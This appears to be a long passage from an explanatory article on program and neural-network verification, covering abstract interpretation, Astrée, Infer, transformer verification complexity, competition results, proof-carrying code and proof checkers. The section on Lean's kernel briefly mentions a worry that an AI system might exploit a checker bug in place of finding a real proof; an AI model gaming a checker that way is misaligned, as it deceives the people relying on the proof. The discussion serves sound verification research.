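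Abstracting the set to an interval and then concretising it has added 1 and 3, because an interval cannot have gaps. Some domains have no abstraction function. In the domain of polygons, for example, a disc has no most precise description, because adding a side always allows a tighter fit. Analysers that use such a domain rely on concretisation alone.

The analyser also needs an abstract version of each operation in the program. If f is the real operation and f♯ the abstract one, f♯ is sound if, for every description a,

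f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)).

The new description is sound if applying the operation to any value that the old description covers gives a value that the new one covers. For "add 2" and the interval [0, 4], the answer [2, 6] is sound and as precise as possible. The answer [2, 10] is sound but less precise, and [2, 5] is unsound because it leaves out 4 + 2. Where two branches of a program meet, the analyser uses a description that covers the results of both.

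| Domain | A description it contains | A fact it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Signs | x is positive | x is below 100 |
| Parity | x is even | x is positive |
| Intervals | x is between 0 and 101 | x is even |
| Octagons (limits on x, y, x + y and x − y) | x + y is at most 9 | x is twice y |

### A loop worked by hand

```
x := 0
while x < 100:
    x := x + 2
```

The program meets its specification, which is that x equals 100 when the loop ends. An interval analysis looks for an interval X that covers every value x has at the loop head, the point just before each test. Let F(X) be the smallest interval that covers the starting value 0 and also covers v + 2 for every v in X below 100. If F(X) lies inside X, then X covers the first value at the loop head, and whenever it covers one value it also covers the next, so it covers them all. The deciders for the five-state busy beavers looked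 for sets of configurations with the same property. An interval with F(X) = X is called a fixpoint, and the smallest fixpoint is the most precise answer this method can give.

Applying F repeatedly to [0, 0] gives [0, 2], [0, 4] and so on, and reaches a fixpoint after 51 rounds. A loop that counted to a billion would need about half a billion rounds, and the calculation would never end for a loop that counts forever. Widening prevents this by guessing. If a bound has moved, the analyser replaces it with infinity.

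1. The analysis starts with [0, 0].
2. F gives [0, 2]. The upper bound has moved, so widening gives [0, ∞).
3. The values in [0, ∞) that pass the test form [0, 99]. Adding 2 gives [2, 101], and including the starting value gives F([0, ∞)) = [0, 101]. This lies inside [0, ∞), so x is at least 0 on every arrival.
4. Narrowing then recovers some of the lost precision by replacing the infinite bound with the one just calculated. The result is [0, 101], which F leaves unchanged.
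5. The loop ends only when x is at least 100, so on exit x is in [100, 101].

The analyser has proved that x ends up as 100 or 101. It cannot confirm that x equals 100, so it raises a false alarm.

The imprecision here comes from the interval domain, not from widening, since the slow calculation also ends at [0, 101]. The interval [0, 100] does contain every value x takes at the loop head, but the analyser cannot confirm this because the interval includes 99, which passes the test and leads to 101, and the interval domain cannot record that x skips 99. Tracking parity as well as the interval rules out 99. Zero is even, and adding 2 to an even number gives another even number. The largest even number below 100 is 98, so the next value is at most 100, and "even and in [0, 100]" is a fixpoint. On exit x is 100, and the false alarm disappears.

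It is hard to tell from a program's text whether an abstract domain will lose precision. *Analyzing Program Analyses* (Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato, 2015) compares two loops that decrease x from 9 while x is above 0. If the loop subtracts 1 each time, intervals give the exact final value, 0. If it subtracts 2, the final value is −1 but intervals give [−1, 0], even though interval subtraction is exact in both cases. In a third loop, x counts down from 9 to 0 while y counts up from 0. Intervals show only that the final value of y is at least 0, because no test limits y. Octagons can record that x + y is always 9, so they give y = 9.

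An analyser can give different verdicts on two programs that behave identically, because its result depends on how the formulas are written. For positive whole numbers y and z, the expressions y × z and y × (z − 1) + y have the same value. An analyser that works out signs one operation at a time finds that the first is positive, but it cannot determine the sign of the second because it cannot determine the sign of z − 1.

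### Why Rice's theorem still holds

An analyser with suitable widening and narrowing always finishes, and sound operations make its verdicts sound, so for any non-trivial semantic property it must raise false alarms on some correct programs, though these need not be programs that engineers care about. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003) point out in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* that for any finite class of programs, some abstract domain gives full precision with little computation. The domain could in principle be little more than a lookup table for those programs. The practical question is whether one domain can handle a large and useful family of programs, including ones that nobody has written yet.

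An analyser has a harder job than a verifier because it has to find a description, not just check a proposed one. Cousot and colleagues formalised this comparison. Any analyser can be used as a verifier by checking whether its result implies the claim. If a domain has finitely many descriptions, a reasonable verifier can also be used as an analyser by running it on each description and combining the ones it confirms. For infinite domains, such as intervals, they prove that no general method turns every reasonable verifier into an equally strong analyser.

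An analyser also cannot obtain the description by running the program and summarising its output, because the next number the program prints may fall outside the interval around the earlier ones. Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026), in *Elusive but Coverable*, prove that summarising a program's output in this way is computable in general only for trivial domains. Abstract interpretation avoids this problem by calculating with descriptions at every step, but it loses precision.

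### No useful domain is exact for every program

An analysis is exact, or "complete", for a program if it gives the same description as collecting all the program's true results and then abstracting them. Every alarm about a claim that the domain can express is then real. Giacobazzi and colleagues prove that only two kinds of domain are exact for all programs. One keeps every set of values as it is, so it simplifies nothing, and the other has "don't know" as its only description.

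For intervals, a short program shows what goes wrong. Let T be any Turing machine.

```
hidden(x):
    if x = 1 then run T on a blank tape, then return 100
    else return 0
```

Suppose T stops and x is always 0 or 2. The output is then always 0, but the smallest interval containing 0 and 2 also contains 1, so a sound interval analysis has to allow for an output of 100. If T never stops, the best interval analysis loses no precision for any set of inputs. Whether intervals are exact for `hidden` therefore depends on whether T stops, which no program can decide for every T.

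Giacobazzi and colleagues prove a stronger result for every non-trivial domain that an analyser could use. No program can list all the programs for which the domain is exact, or all those for which it is not. Given a program that lists only members of one of these groups, one can always construct a member it misses, much as one can construct an unproved Gödel sentence for any consistent system. An analyser therefore can't always determine whether an alarm might be false. It can in some cases, and Giacobazzi and colleagues supply rules for proving exactness. They suggest that engineers look first at alarms from analyses that have been proved exact.

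Carpenter and Giacobazzi show that the problem generally gets no easier if the analysis has to be exact only for one given range of inputs, since no program can list all the programs that meet this weaker requirement either. However, a program can list enough of them to include at least one for each behaviour that any of them has. This gives some support to the idea of rewriting code to suit the analyser, but it isn't yet a method for doing so, because the transformations that produce the list may change what a program does.

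Two other recent results help with particular programs. *The Best of Abstract Interpretations* (Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2025) gives a logic for proving that an analyser's result is the best its domain allows. The result [100, 101] for the counting loop would fail this test, because the domain also contains [100, 100]. If a result passes, a user who needs more precision knows to change the domain. *Monotonicity and the Precision of Program Analysis* (Campion, Dalla Preda and colleagues, 2024) proves that monotone programs, in which a larger input never gives a smaller output, have an exact analysis for certain numerical domains and inputs. The ends of the input range determine the ends of the output range.

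False alarms also can't be limited to programs with some peculiar behaviour, as Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2021) prove in *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics* using a generalised form of Rice's theorem. Suppose a sound verifier for "never outputs a number above 100" always finishes. It must reject every program that always outputs 101. By their theorem, it then also rejects at least one program for every computable function, even the function that always outputs 0. A rejection alone therefore gives no information about which function a program computes. They similarly prove that a sound verifier for "takes at least cubic time" must reject even some programs that take exponential time.

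These theorems apply to Turing-complete languages and can fail for more restricted programs. Baldan and colleagues give an example in which programs assign only linear expressions to their variables, such as x := 2y + 1, and the analysis treats every branch as possible. For these programs, an algorithm by Michael Karr finds all the linear equations that always hold between the variables at each point. If the programs can also test whether two variables are equal, they become Turing-complete, and it is undecidable whether a given equation always holds.

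### Astrée and the Airbus flight-control programs

The best-known success of abstract interpretation also came from restricting the programs. In November 2001 a team at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, including both Cousots, began work on Astrée, an analyser for programs written in C. It aims to prove the absence of run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading beyond the end of an array or producing a number too large to store. Two years later it proved this for the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. The analysis of the program's 132,000 lines took 1 hour 20 minutes and 300 megabytes of memory on an ordinary PC, and raised no false alarms. Airbus was using Astrée on the A380's flight-control code by the end of 2004, a few months before that aircraft's first flight.

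General-purpose analysers of the time were much less precise, typically raising false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a rate of 1% would mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations that could fail. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that with a 5% rate on a few hundred thousand lines of code, it would take several person-years to show by hand that no error was possible.

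Astrée was built for programs that repeat one cycle forever, reading the sensors, computing, writing the outputs, and waiting for the next clock tick. Another program generates most of the code from diagrams that control engineers draw. The code does not allocate memory while running, does not use recursion, and uses pointers only in simple ways.

Blanchet and colleagues began with an existing analyser and one program from this family that had run for ten years without a run-time error. They could therefore presume that every alarm was false. They traced a few alarms back to the point where the analysis had lost precision, improved the analyser there and ran it again. One improvement typically removed dozens or even hundreds of alarms. Several of the improvements were new domains:

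- **Decision trees.** A program may store the answer to "is X zero?" in a variable B, and later divide by X only if B is false. Separate descriptions of B and X cannot show that this is safe. A decision tree keeps one description of X for when B is true and another for when it is false.
- **Ellipsoids.** A digital filter, which smooths a signal, computes each output partly from its earlier outputs. The real outputs stay within limits, but intervals for them may grow in every cycle. An ellipse can describe how two successive outputs limit each other, and so keep the analysis within bounds.
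- **Octagons**, which the team adapted to allow for the rounding errors in computer arithmetic.

They also refined widening. A bound can move to the next number on a prepared list instead of jumping straight to infinity, or the analyser can delay widening for a few rounds.

In *Astrée* (2007), Airbus engineers Delmas and Souyris describe what it took to apply the finished tool to another program in the family. The program had about 200,000 lines and more than 10,000 global variables, and each analysis took about six hours.

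| Change before the run | Alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 467 |
| Widen intervals half as often | 327 |
| In one routine, analyse each position in a table separately | 11 |

The first change dealt with a common routine in which the calculated ranges grew sharply, in one place by a factor of 200. The engineers could not fix this themselves, so Astrée's developers added a setting for it. The second dealt with a routine that divides by the difference between neighbouring entries in a table. In the case they examined, neighbouring entries always differ by more than 1, but the analyser had not kept the information that the two entries were neighbours, so it warned of a division by zero.

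At least one of the last 11 alarms was real. The program checked that two hardware registers held large enough numbers, then read them again and divided by their sum, but both could have changed to zero between the two reads. Delmas and Souyris report that an engineer who was not an expert in such tools eventually reduced the number of alarms to zero.

Reaching zero alarms matters because one alarm can hide others. Suppose a program writes to element i of a four-element array, and i may be as high as 10. Astrée flags this line, then analyses the rest of the program as if i had been within range, because anything might happen after a write outside the array. If the write can go out of range, it might set another variable to zero, and a later division by that variable would fail without any warning from Astrée. Engineers therefore have to investigate every alarm before they can rely on the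 absence of alarms elsewhere.

The proof also depends on the assumptions the engineers give the analyser about the outside world. They supply the range of each sensor reading, a limit on the number of cycles (3.6 million in the Airbus example) and facts about functions written elsewhere, for instance that a sine lies between −1 and 1. If one of these assumptions is wrong, the program may fail despite the proof.

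A flight-control program can be free of run-time errors and still steer the aircraft in the wrong direction. But Airbus didn't have to write a specification for this limited property, because the rules of the C language already determine what counts as a run-time error. To show that the program steers the aircraft correctly, Airbus would have needed an exact definition of "correctly" and a much more difficult proof.

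Astrée is not automatically as precise on other programs. Delmas and Souyris also tried it on avionics software that converts messages between formats, which is at the edge of the family of programs Astrée was designed for. It raised few false alarms, but removing one of them again required help from Astrée's developers. They warn that any change to a program may make the analysis too imprecise, so the supplier has to be ready to adapt the tool.

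Programs whose parts run at the same time proved even harder to analyse. A later version, AstréeA, was applied to a 1.6-million-line Airbus program of this kind. ANR's *INS*, a project page of the French research funding agency, reports that after four years of work AstréeA could analyse the whole program, but with many alarms.

### Infer and code that changes every day

Few software companies could work under Astrée's restrictions. Facebook, now Meta, had hundreds of millions of lines of code that thousands of engineers were constantly changing. In 2013 it bought Infer, an analyser that Cristiano Calcagno, Dino Distefano and others had developed from academic research. According to an impact case study for the REF, the British assessment of university research, Infer checks Java, C++ and Objective-C code for memory errors and runs continuously on the code behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

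Infer also computes with descriptions, but for a different purpose. It analyses each procedure separately and stores a summary of what the procedure needs and does. When a programmer changes one procedure, Infer can reuse the summaries of the others instead of starting again. The summaries also let it find errors that involve several procedures. For example, one procedure might return an empty reference in rare cases, while another, in a different file, uses the result without checking it. Tools that examine each procedure in isolation miss such errors. Facebook's *Finding inter-procedural bugs at scale with Infer static analyzer* reports that they make up the majority of several types of bug that Infer has found.

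Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), judge their tools by whether engineers act on the reports and by which important bugs the tools miss. They use engineers' judgement and data from live products to decide which bugs are important. By this standard, a tool that misses some errors can be better than a sound one whose warnings nobody reads. Infer can therefore handle ordinary code, with all the features that Astrée's programs could not use. But if Infer reports nothing about a program, that does not prove the program is free of memory errors.

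## How far neural networks can be verified

Astrée and Infer check handwritten programs. A neural network is simpler in some ways. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds the results and applies a simple function. In a feed-forward network, the calculation passes through a fixed series of layers without loops, so it always ends. Networks are still hard to verify because they have so many units, and because ordinary training does not favour networks whose properties have short proofs.

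### One run, and an agent with a memory

A language model reads a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), adds another token to the end and repeats. Most language models are transformers, networks in which each position in the text can draw on information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. In theory a transformer can read a text of any length, but *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that real ones have a fixed maximum, for example 256,000 tokens.

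Deployed models calculate with a fixed number of digits, so within one context window they are finite machines. Exactly stated questions about what a model can write in that window are therefore decidable, but they may be intractable. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 256,000 tokens, there are about 10^1,280,000 full-length prompts to check.

Proofs that transformers are Turing-complete assume that at least one of these limits is absent. According to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if it can write unlimited intermediate steps before answering. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) does not require the model to round its attention scores to a fixed precision.

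An agent that can read and write files comes closer to the unlimited case. It can use the files as the tape of a Turing machine, and even a small network with a short context window can run the machine, because it only has to look up one entry in the rule table at each step. If the agent imitates a universal machine and has unlimited storage, no program can decide, for all possible file contents, whether the agent will ever stop. Real storage is finite, but a one-terabyte disk has so many possible contents that this limit helps little. Limiting the number of steps with a counter, as Melo and colleagues propose for agents, helps more.

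### The cost of an exact answer

Much of the theory concerns networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within stated limits makes such a network's output violate a given linear condition. Agarwal's trilemma for verifiers relies on this result.

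The reason is that a small network can encode a logic puzzle, such as finding true-or-false values for variables that satisfy a list of clauses like "a or b or not c". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1.

- The network computes 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))) for this clause. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, the result is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false.
- For each variable x, it computes the penalty x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is 0 if x is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between.

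One output adds up the clauses and another adds up the penalties. A puzzle with 50 clauses has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output 50 and the second 0. A method that could always quickly verify when no such input exists could also quickly solve every such puzzle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 similar puzzles that this annual contest uses to test verifiers, because the answers are known in advance.

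How hard it is to verify a transformer depends on the assumptions made about text length and precision. In the table, a transformer "accepts" a text if its final output is above a threshold. Acceptance could stand for any behaviour that a verifier wants to rule out.

| Transformers covered | Text length | Precision | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two attention layers | Limited | Finite | Do all permitted texts avoid a given output? | co-NP-complete |
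| Any number of layers, unique hard attention | Unlimited | Fixed | Does it accept any text? Do two transformers accept the same texts? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Two softmax attention layers | Unlimited | Unlimited | Does it accept any text? | Undecidable |

*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves that, for texts of limited length, establishing that no text produces the output is co-NP-complete. This means that a text that does produce the output is quick to check, but no known method can quickly establish, in every case, that no such text exists.

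Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, prove the EXPSPACE result. Here the memory that a verifier needs can grow exponentially with the size of the transformer, and under standard assumptions its running time grows doubly exponentially. The reason is that a small transformer can insist on an extremely long input. It can accept only complete records of a counter, set out in rows:

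1. Each row holds a number with 2ⁿ binary digits, and each digit carries a label of about n bits giving its position.
2. Attention lets the transformer compare a digit with the most recent earlier digit that has the same label, which is the one directly above it.
3. The transformer can therefore check that each row is one more than the row before, all the way from 0 to the largest possible number.

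The transformer's size grows only as a fixed power of n, but the shortest text it accepts has at least 2^(2ⁿ) rows. For n = 10, that number has 309 digits. A verifier that tried only shorter texts would wrongly conclude that the transformer accepts nothing.

No deployed model could read a text of that length, so the co-NP result applies more closely to deployed models. The EXPSPACE proof also assumes unique hard attention, in which each position draws on exactly one other position. Deployed models use softmax attention, which takes a weighted average over many positions, and Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the same question for softmax at fixed precision to future work. They suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot encode such large counters and may therefore be easier to verify.

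*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with unlimited precision, it is undecidable whether a transformer accepts at least one text. Two attention layers are enough for a transformer to count how often each token occurs and to test polynomial equations in those counts. For example, one such transformer accepts a text exactly when the number x of a's and the number y of b's satisfy x² = 2y² + 1. It accepts "aaabb" and its rearrangements, because 3² = 2 × 2² + 1. A program that could decide whether each transformer accepts at least one text could therefore decide whether each polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no program can do this.

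The transformer works with averages, such as the fraction of tokens that are a's, and longer texts require more digits to tell these fractions apart. If the precision is fixed, different counts round to the same value once the text is long enough, and the construction fails.

### Splitting cases and propagating bounds

An exact method for verifying ReLU networks uses the fact that each unit either outputs its summed input unchanged (on) or outputs 0 (off).

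1. Choose "on" or "off" for every unit.
2. With these choices fixed, the output is a linear function of the input, and the inputs that lead to these choices are those satisfying certain linear inequalities.
3. Linear programming, a standard and fast technique, finds out whether any of these inputs violates the specification.
4. Repeat this for every combination of choices. A violation is a counterexample, and if there is none in any combination, the property holds.

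This verifier is sound and complete, but a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try.

Bound propagation is much cheaper. It applies abstract interpretation to the network, calculating limits on each unit's output from the limits on its inputs, one layer after another. The results are sound, but they may be too loose to prove anything. Take this network, where x lies between −1 and 1:

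```
u = max(0, x)
v = max(0, x)
y = u - v
```

The output y is always 0. An interval analysis bounds u and v each between 0 and 1, and therefore bounds y between −1 and 1. It doesn't track that u and v depend on the same x, so it includes the impossible case where u is 1 and v is 0. An analyser that also records the relation u = v gets the exact answer.

Trained networks rarely contain exact copies of a unit, so verifiers usually record a more general relationship by placing each unit's output between two straight lines. Here, max(0, x) is never above (x + 1)/2 and never below x/2. So y is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2, which is 1/2 whatever x is, and at least −1/2. These bounds prove that y stays below 0.6, which intervals could not do.

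They are not enough to prove that y stays below 0.4. To prove this, the verifier can split the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, both units output x, so y is x − x = 0. If x is at most 0, both units output 0, so y is again 0.

The best current tools combine the two methods. They calculate bounds for the whole range of inputs. If the bounds do not settle the question, the tools split on a unit that could be either on or off and calculate new bounds for each case. Many units never need splitting, because the bounds already show that they stay on, or stay off, for every input in the range. Tools can also adjust the slopes of the lines. In the example, any lower line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 would be sound, but a slope of 0 would give −1 to 1 again. α,β-CROWN, the winning tool of 2025, searches for good slopes automatically and does most of its calculations on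 graphics processors.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2025 competition

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and gives a score to each of five possible instructions. Katz and colleagues used these networks in 2017 to demonstrate Reluplex, an exact verifier that puts off splitting a unit for as long as possible. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

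By 2025 this had become an easy problem. Three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 problems (95%) in the main track of the 2025 competition. That percentage makes the field look slightly more capable than it is, because 1,080 of the problems concern two tiny networks. The table shows the same tool's results on some individual tests, including three (the vision transformers, VGG16 and traffic signs) from a secondary track.

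| Networks | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | All points in a box around a sentence get the right label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | The certificate is valid in every state within given limits | 12 of 12 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small changes to an image do not change its label | 125 of 200 |
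| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Small changes to an image do not change its label | 43 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to an image do not change its label | 129 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to chosen pixels do not change the label | 18 of 18 |

Problems count as "settled" even when the tool found a counterexample. All 43 traffic-sign results were counterexamples, so the tool proved none of those networks stable. It also found counterexamples for 647 of the 1,080 sentence problems.

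Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the largest of the vision transformers, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change, and a change that small leaves most units fixed on or off. The vision-transformer test also excludes problems that a simple verifier could solve, so 125 of 200 understates how often such a proof succeeds. But these transformers are unusually easy to verify, because they have only two or three layers, use a simpler replacement for one standard component, and were trained to resist small changes. They label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

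The safety certificates come closer to the proof an engineer would want. Each is a network meant to mark out a set of safe states that a controlled machine will never leave. The verifier checks this for every state within given limits, not just those near a few examples. This is possible because the whole system has two to six dimensions and a precise mathematical description.

A verifier is a program and may contain bugs. The α,β-CROWN team proposed a competition test of 50 problems that each contain a hidden counterexample, and two tools wrongly declared the property true in 12 and 18 of them, respectively. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV reported that 190 of 200 properties held, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so the two disagreed at least 19 times. NNV includes a statistical method for larger networks that offers only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues would eventually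 like to require every tool to produce a proof that others can check.

They also found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another. Because computers round their results, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A proof about a network's exact mathematical function may therefore not hold for the deployed network when the output is very close to the limit set by the property.

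### Why attention is harder

According to *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), transformers are harder to verify than ordinary feed-forward networks because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and because it uses softmax, which turns scores into weights using exponentials and division. Bounds on products are often loose. If x lies between −1 and 1, for example, interval arithmetic gives the same range for x times x, although a square is never negative.

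Case-splitting is much less effective on transformers. Even after every ReLU unit is fixed as on or off, the products and exponentials in attention keep the network nonlinear, so linear programming can't complete the verification. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that complete methods scale poorly to attention layers. It certifies what attention does inside the model as well as the final output, but shows the practical use of this on a model with only 1,218 parameters. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) says that researchers have so far addressed the verification of transformers "only sparingly".

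### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

General-purpose verifiers work from a network's weights without using an explanation of how the network solves its task. A proof that uses such an explanation can be much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers.

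Suppose a model has to output the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. The simplest proof of its accuracy runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs and counts the correct answers. But the model may work by paying most attention to the largest number and then copying whatever it attends to. A proof can check from the parameters that larger numbers attract more attention and that the copying works. This mostly means comparing numbers in pairs, and there are only 4,096 pairs. The proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

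The result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy over all inputs, which is in effect a proof of capability. Unlike the guarantees in the competition, it allows some wrong answers and does not identify which inputs produce them. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof and applied them to models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and a more faithful account of how the model works gave a tighter bound.

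The main obstacle to the proof was "structureless errors", small irregularities in the parameters that follow no pattern anyone can describe. Each is harmless in practice, but the proof has to allow for the worst case, in which their harmful effects all add up, and these allowances accumulate from one step to the next. This is a serious problem for larger models, which have more steps and presumably more irregularities.

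Later researchers proved useful bounds for transformers that do modular addition (clock arithmetic) and related operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the bottleneck for larger models is that people have had to write these proofs by hand.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) changes the model to make it easier to verify. The paper takes a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, removes a component called normalisation after training, and replaces some attention heads with short programs. It then verifies a small circuit that closes quotation marks. The guarantee covers 1,280 specified prompts, so anyone could check the model's answers by running it on all of them. The verification adds knowledge of how the model reaches those answers, though the rest of the model remains unverified.

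### Replacing the network with a program

Another option is to verify a program that does the same job as a transformer. C-RASP is a small programming language designed to express the kinds of task that transformers can learn, mainly by counting. A program that recognises correctly nested brackets looks roughly like this:

```
opened = number of "[" so far
closed = number of "]" so far
bad    = closed > opened
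accept = bad has never been true, and opened = closed
```

Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, present the first automatic verifier for C-RASP. It translates each program into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems, and passes the result to an existing model checker. The model checker can prove, for texts of every length, that two programs accept the same texts, or that one accepts only texts the other also accepts. It can't always succeed, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary C-RASP program accepts any text. On the test programs, however, the tool needed at most 300 seconds, including the time to find a program.

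The method finds a program by making random changes to candidates and keeping promising ones until a program fits a set of examples. It does not extract the program from a trained transformer, and Jiang and colleagues say that existing translations work only for certain idealised transformers. The proof therefore covers only the program, so a user who wants the guarantee has to run the program instead of the network. That is reasonable for a task involving brackets, but nobody has a short program that does what a general language model does.

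### The distance to frontier models

Frontier models are far larger than any network in these experiments. OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020, over 1,000 times as many as VGG16 and more than two million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. Developers now often keep the size of their best models secret. These ratios do not show that verification is impossible, because difficulty also depends on the property and the model's design, but no current method comes close to verifying a whole frontier model.

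Even with faster verifiers, people would still have to decide what to prove. The typical property in the competition is that small changes to an input don't change the label the network assigns. This is easy to state for images, where "small" can mean that no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range. Text has no equally natural measure. Adding the one word "not" may reverse a sentence's meaning, while rewording the whole sentence may preserve it.

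The sentence classifiers in the competition show how researchers get around this. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point. The researchers generate variations of the sentence that keep its meaning, convert these too, and draw a box around the resulting points. The verifier tries to prove that a small second network gives every point in the box the right label, for example that the user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The box may contain points that no sentence produces, and other rewordings may fall outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* acknowledges a similar weakness in its method, which also changes the numbers directly instead of changing words.

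Stability is also a much weaker property than honesty or harmlessness. A model that gives the same false answer to every version of a question is stable. Verifying honesty would require an exact definition that relates what a model writes to what it internally represents as true, and nobody has one that applies to a network's parameters. A developer could specify that a model never prints a particular password, but the model might still reveal it by spelling it backwards. Ruling out each such case makes the specification longer, and it is hard to know when the specification is complete.

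Evidence about how frontier models behave therefore comes from testing and monitoring, not from proof.

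## Checking proofs of single answers and programs

No current method can verify a whole frontier model, but many uses don't require that. Someone who asks a model for an answer or a program needs only that output to be correct. If the model supplies a proof with each output and a small, trusted program checks the proof, nobody needs to understand how the model works.

A written proof is a finite text, so a checker can test each step against the rules and stop at the end. Undecidability affects the search for proofs, because in any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, no program can determine for every statement whether it has a proof. Nor can any computable formula give an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof for every provable statement. If one could, a program could determine whether a statement has a proof by trying every text up to that length. A model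 that must supply proofs will therefore sometimes have to abstain, but a sound checker won't accept a proof of a false statement.

### Code that carries its proof

George Necula proposed this arrangement for software in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). The receiver publishes a safety policy, for example that no program may write outside the memory it has been given. The supplier sends a program together with a proof that it obeys the policy. Suppose the program clears an array with 100 places, numbered 0 to 99:

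```
i := 0
while i < 100:
    a[i] := 0
    i := i + 1
```

The supplier adds a hint, that i is between 0 and 100 whenever the program reaches the loop's test. From the program and the hint, the receiver's computer derives three statements that the proof must establish:

1. The hint is true at the start, when i is 0.
2. If the hint is true and i is below 100, then i is between 0 and 99, so the program writes inside the array.
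3. In that case i + 1 is between 1 and 100, so the hint is true at the next test as well.

The supplier, who knows why the loop works, provides the hint that an abstract interpreter would have to find on its own. The receiver doesn't need to trust the supplier or the tools that produced the program and the proof. If an attacker alters the program in transit, either the proof no longer matches it or the altered program also obeys the policy. The proof shows only that the program obeys the policy, so the program may still be useless.

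### Proof checkers

Lean, which contributors used for the second version of the five-state busy beaver proof, is a language for writing programs and proofs. Freer and Subramanian describe its design in *Lean* (2026) as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. Authors can leave out routine calculations, which the kernel carries out when it checks the proof, so even a short proof can take a long time to check.

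The kernel itself can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that several were found in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof, though Breitner had not seen one do so without being asked.

Checking each proof with several independently written checkers reduces this risk. Breitner wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. That proof assumes set theory, and by Gödel's second theorem some outside assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

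### Models that prove their own answers

A model's average score on a test says little about the particular answer in front of a user. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, therefore study models that give an answer and then convince a fixed, hand-written verifier that it is right. Their experiments use simple arithmetic. Suppose a model claims that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21, and offers the numbers −3 and 7 as its proof. The verifier checks that:

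- 21 divides 1,071 (it goes 51 times);
- 21 divides 462 (it goes 22 times);
- −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21.

The first two checks show that 21 is a common divisor. The third shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides the left-hand side, and therefore divides 21. No wrong answer can pass all three checks, however the model works internally. But a model can give a correct answer without being able to prove it. A small transformer that nearly always gave the correct divisor could at first prove only about 60% of its answers. This rose to about 96% when the training examples included intermediate working.

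Some verifiers make random choices and have a small chance of error. Suppose a model outputs C as the product of two large matrices (square tables of numbers), A and B. The verifier picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so the chance that a wrong product passes 20 independent trials is less than one in a million.

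Amit and colleagues call the highest chance of accepting a wrong answer the soundness error, s. This limit must hold for every question and against every prover, including one that knows how the verifier works and has unlimited computing power. The guarantee about the model is only an average over questions. If the model convinces the verifier on 90% of questions and s is 1%, it answers at least 89% of all questions correctly.

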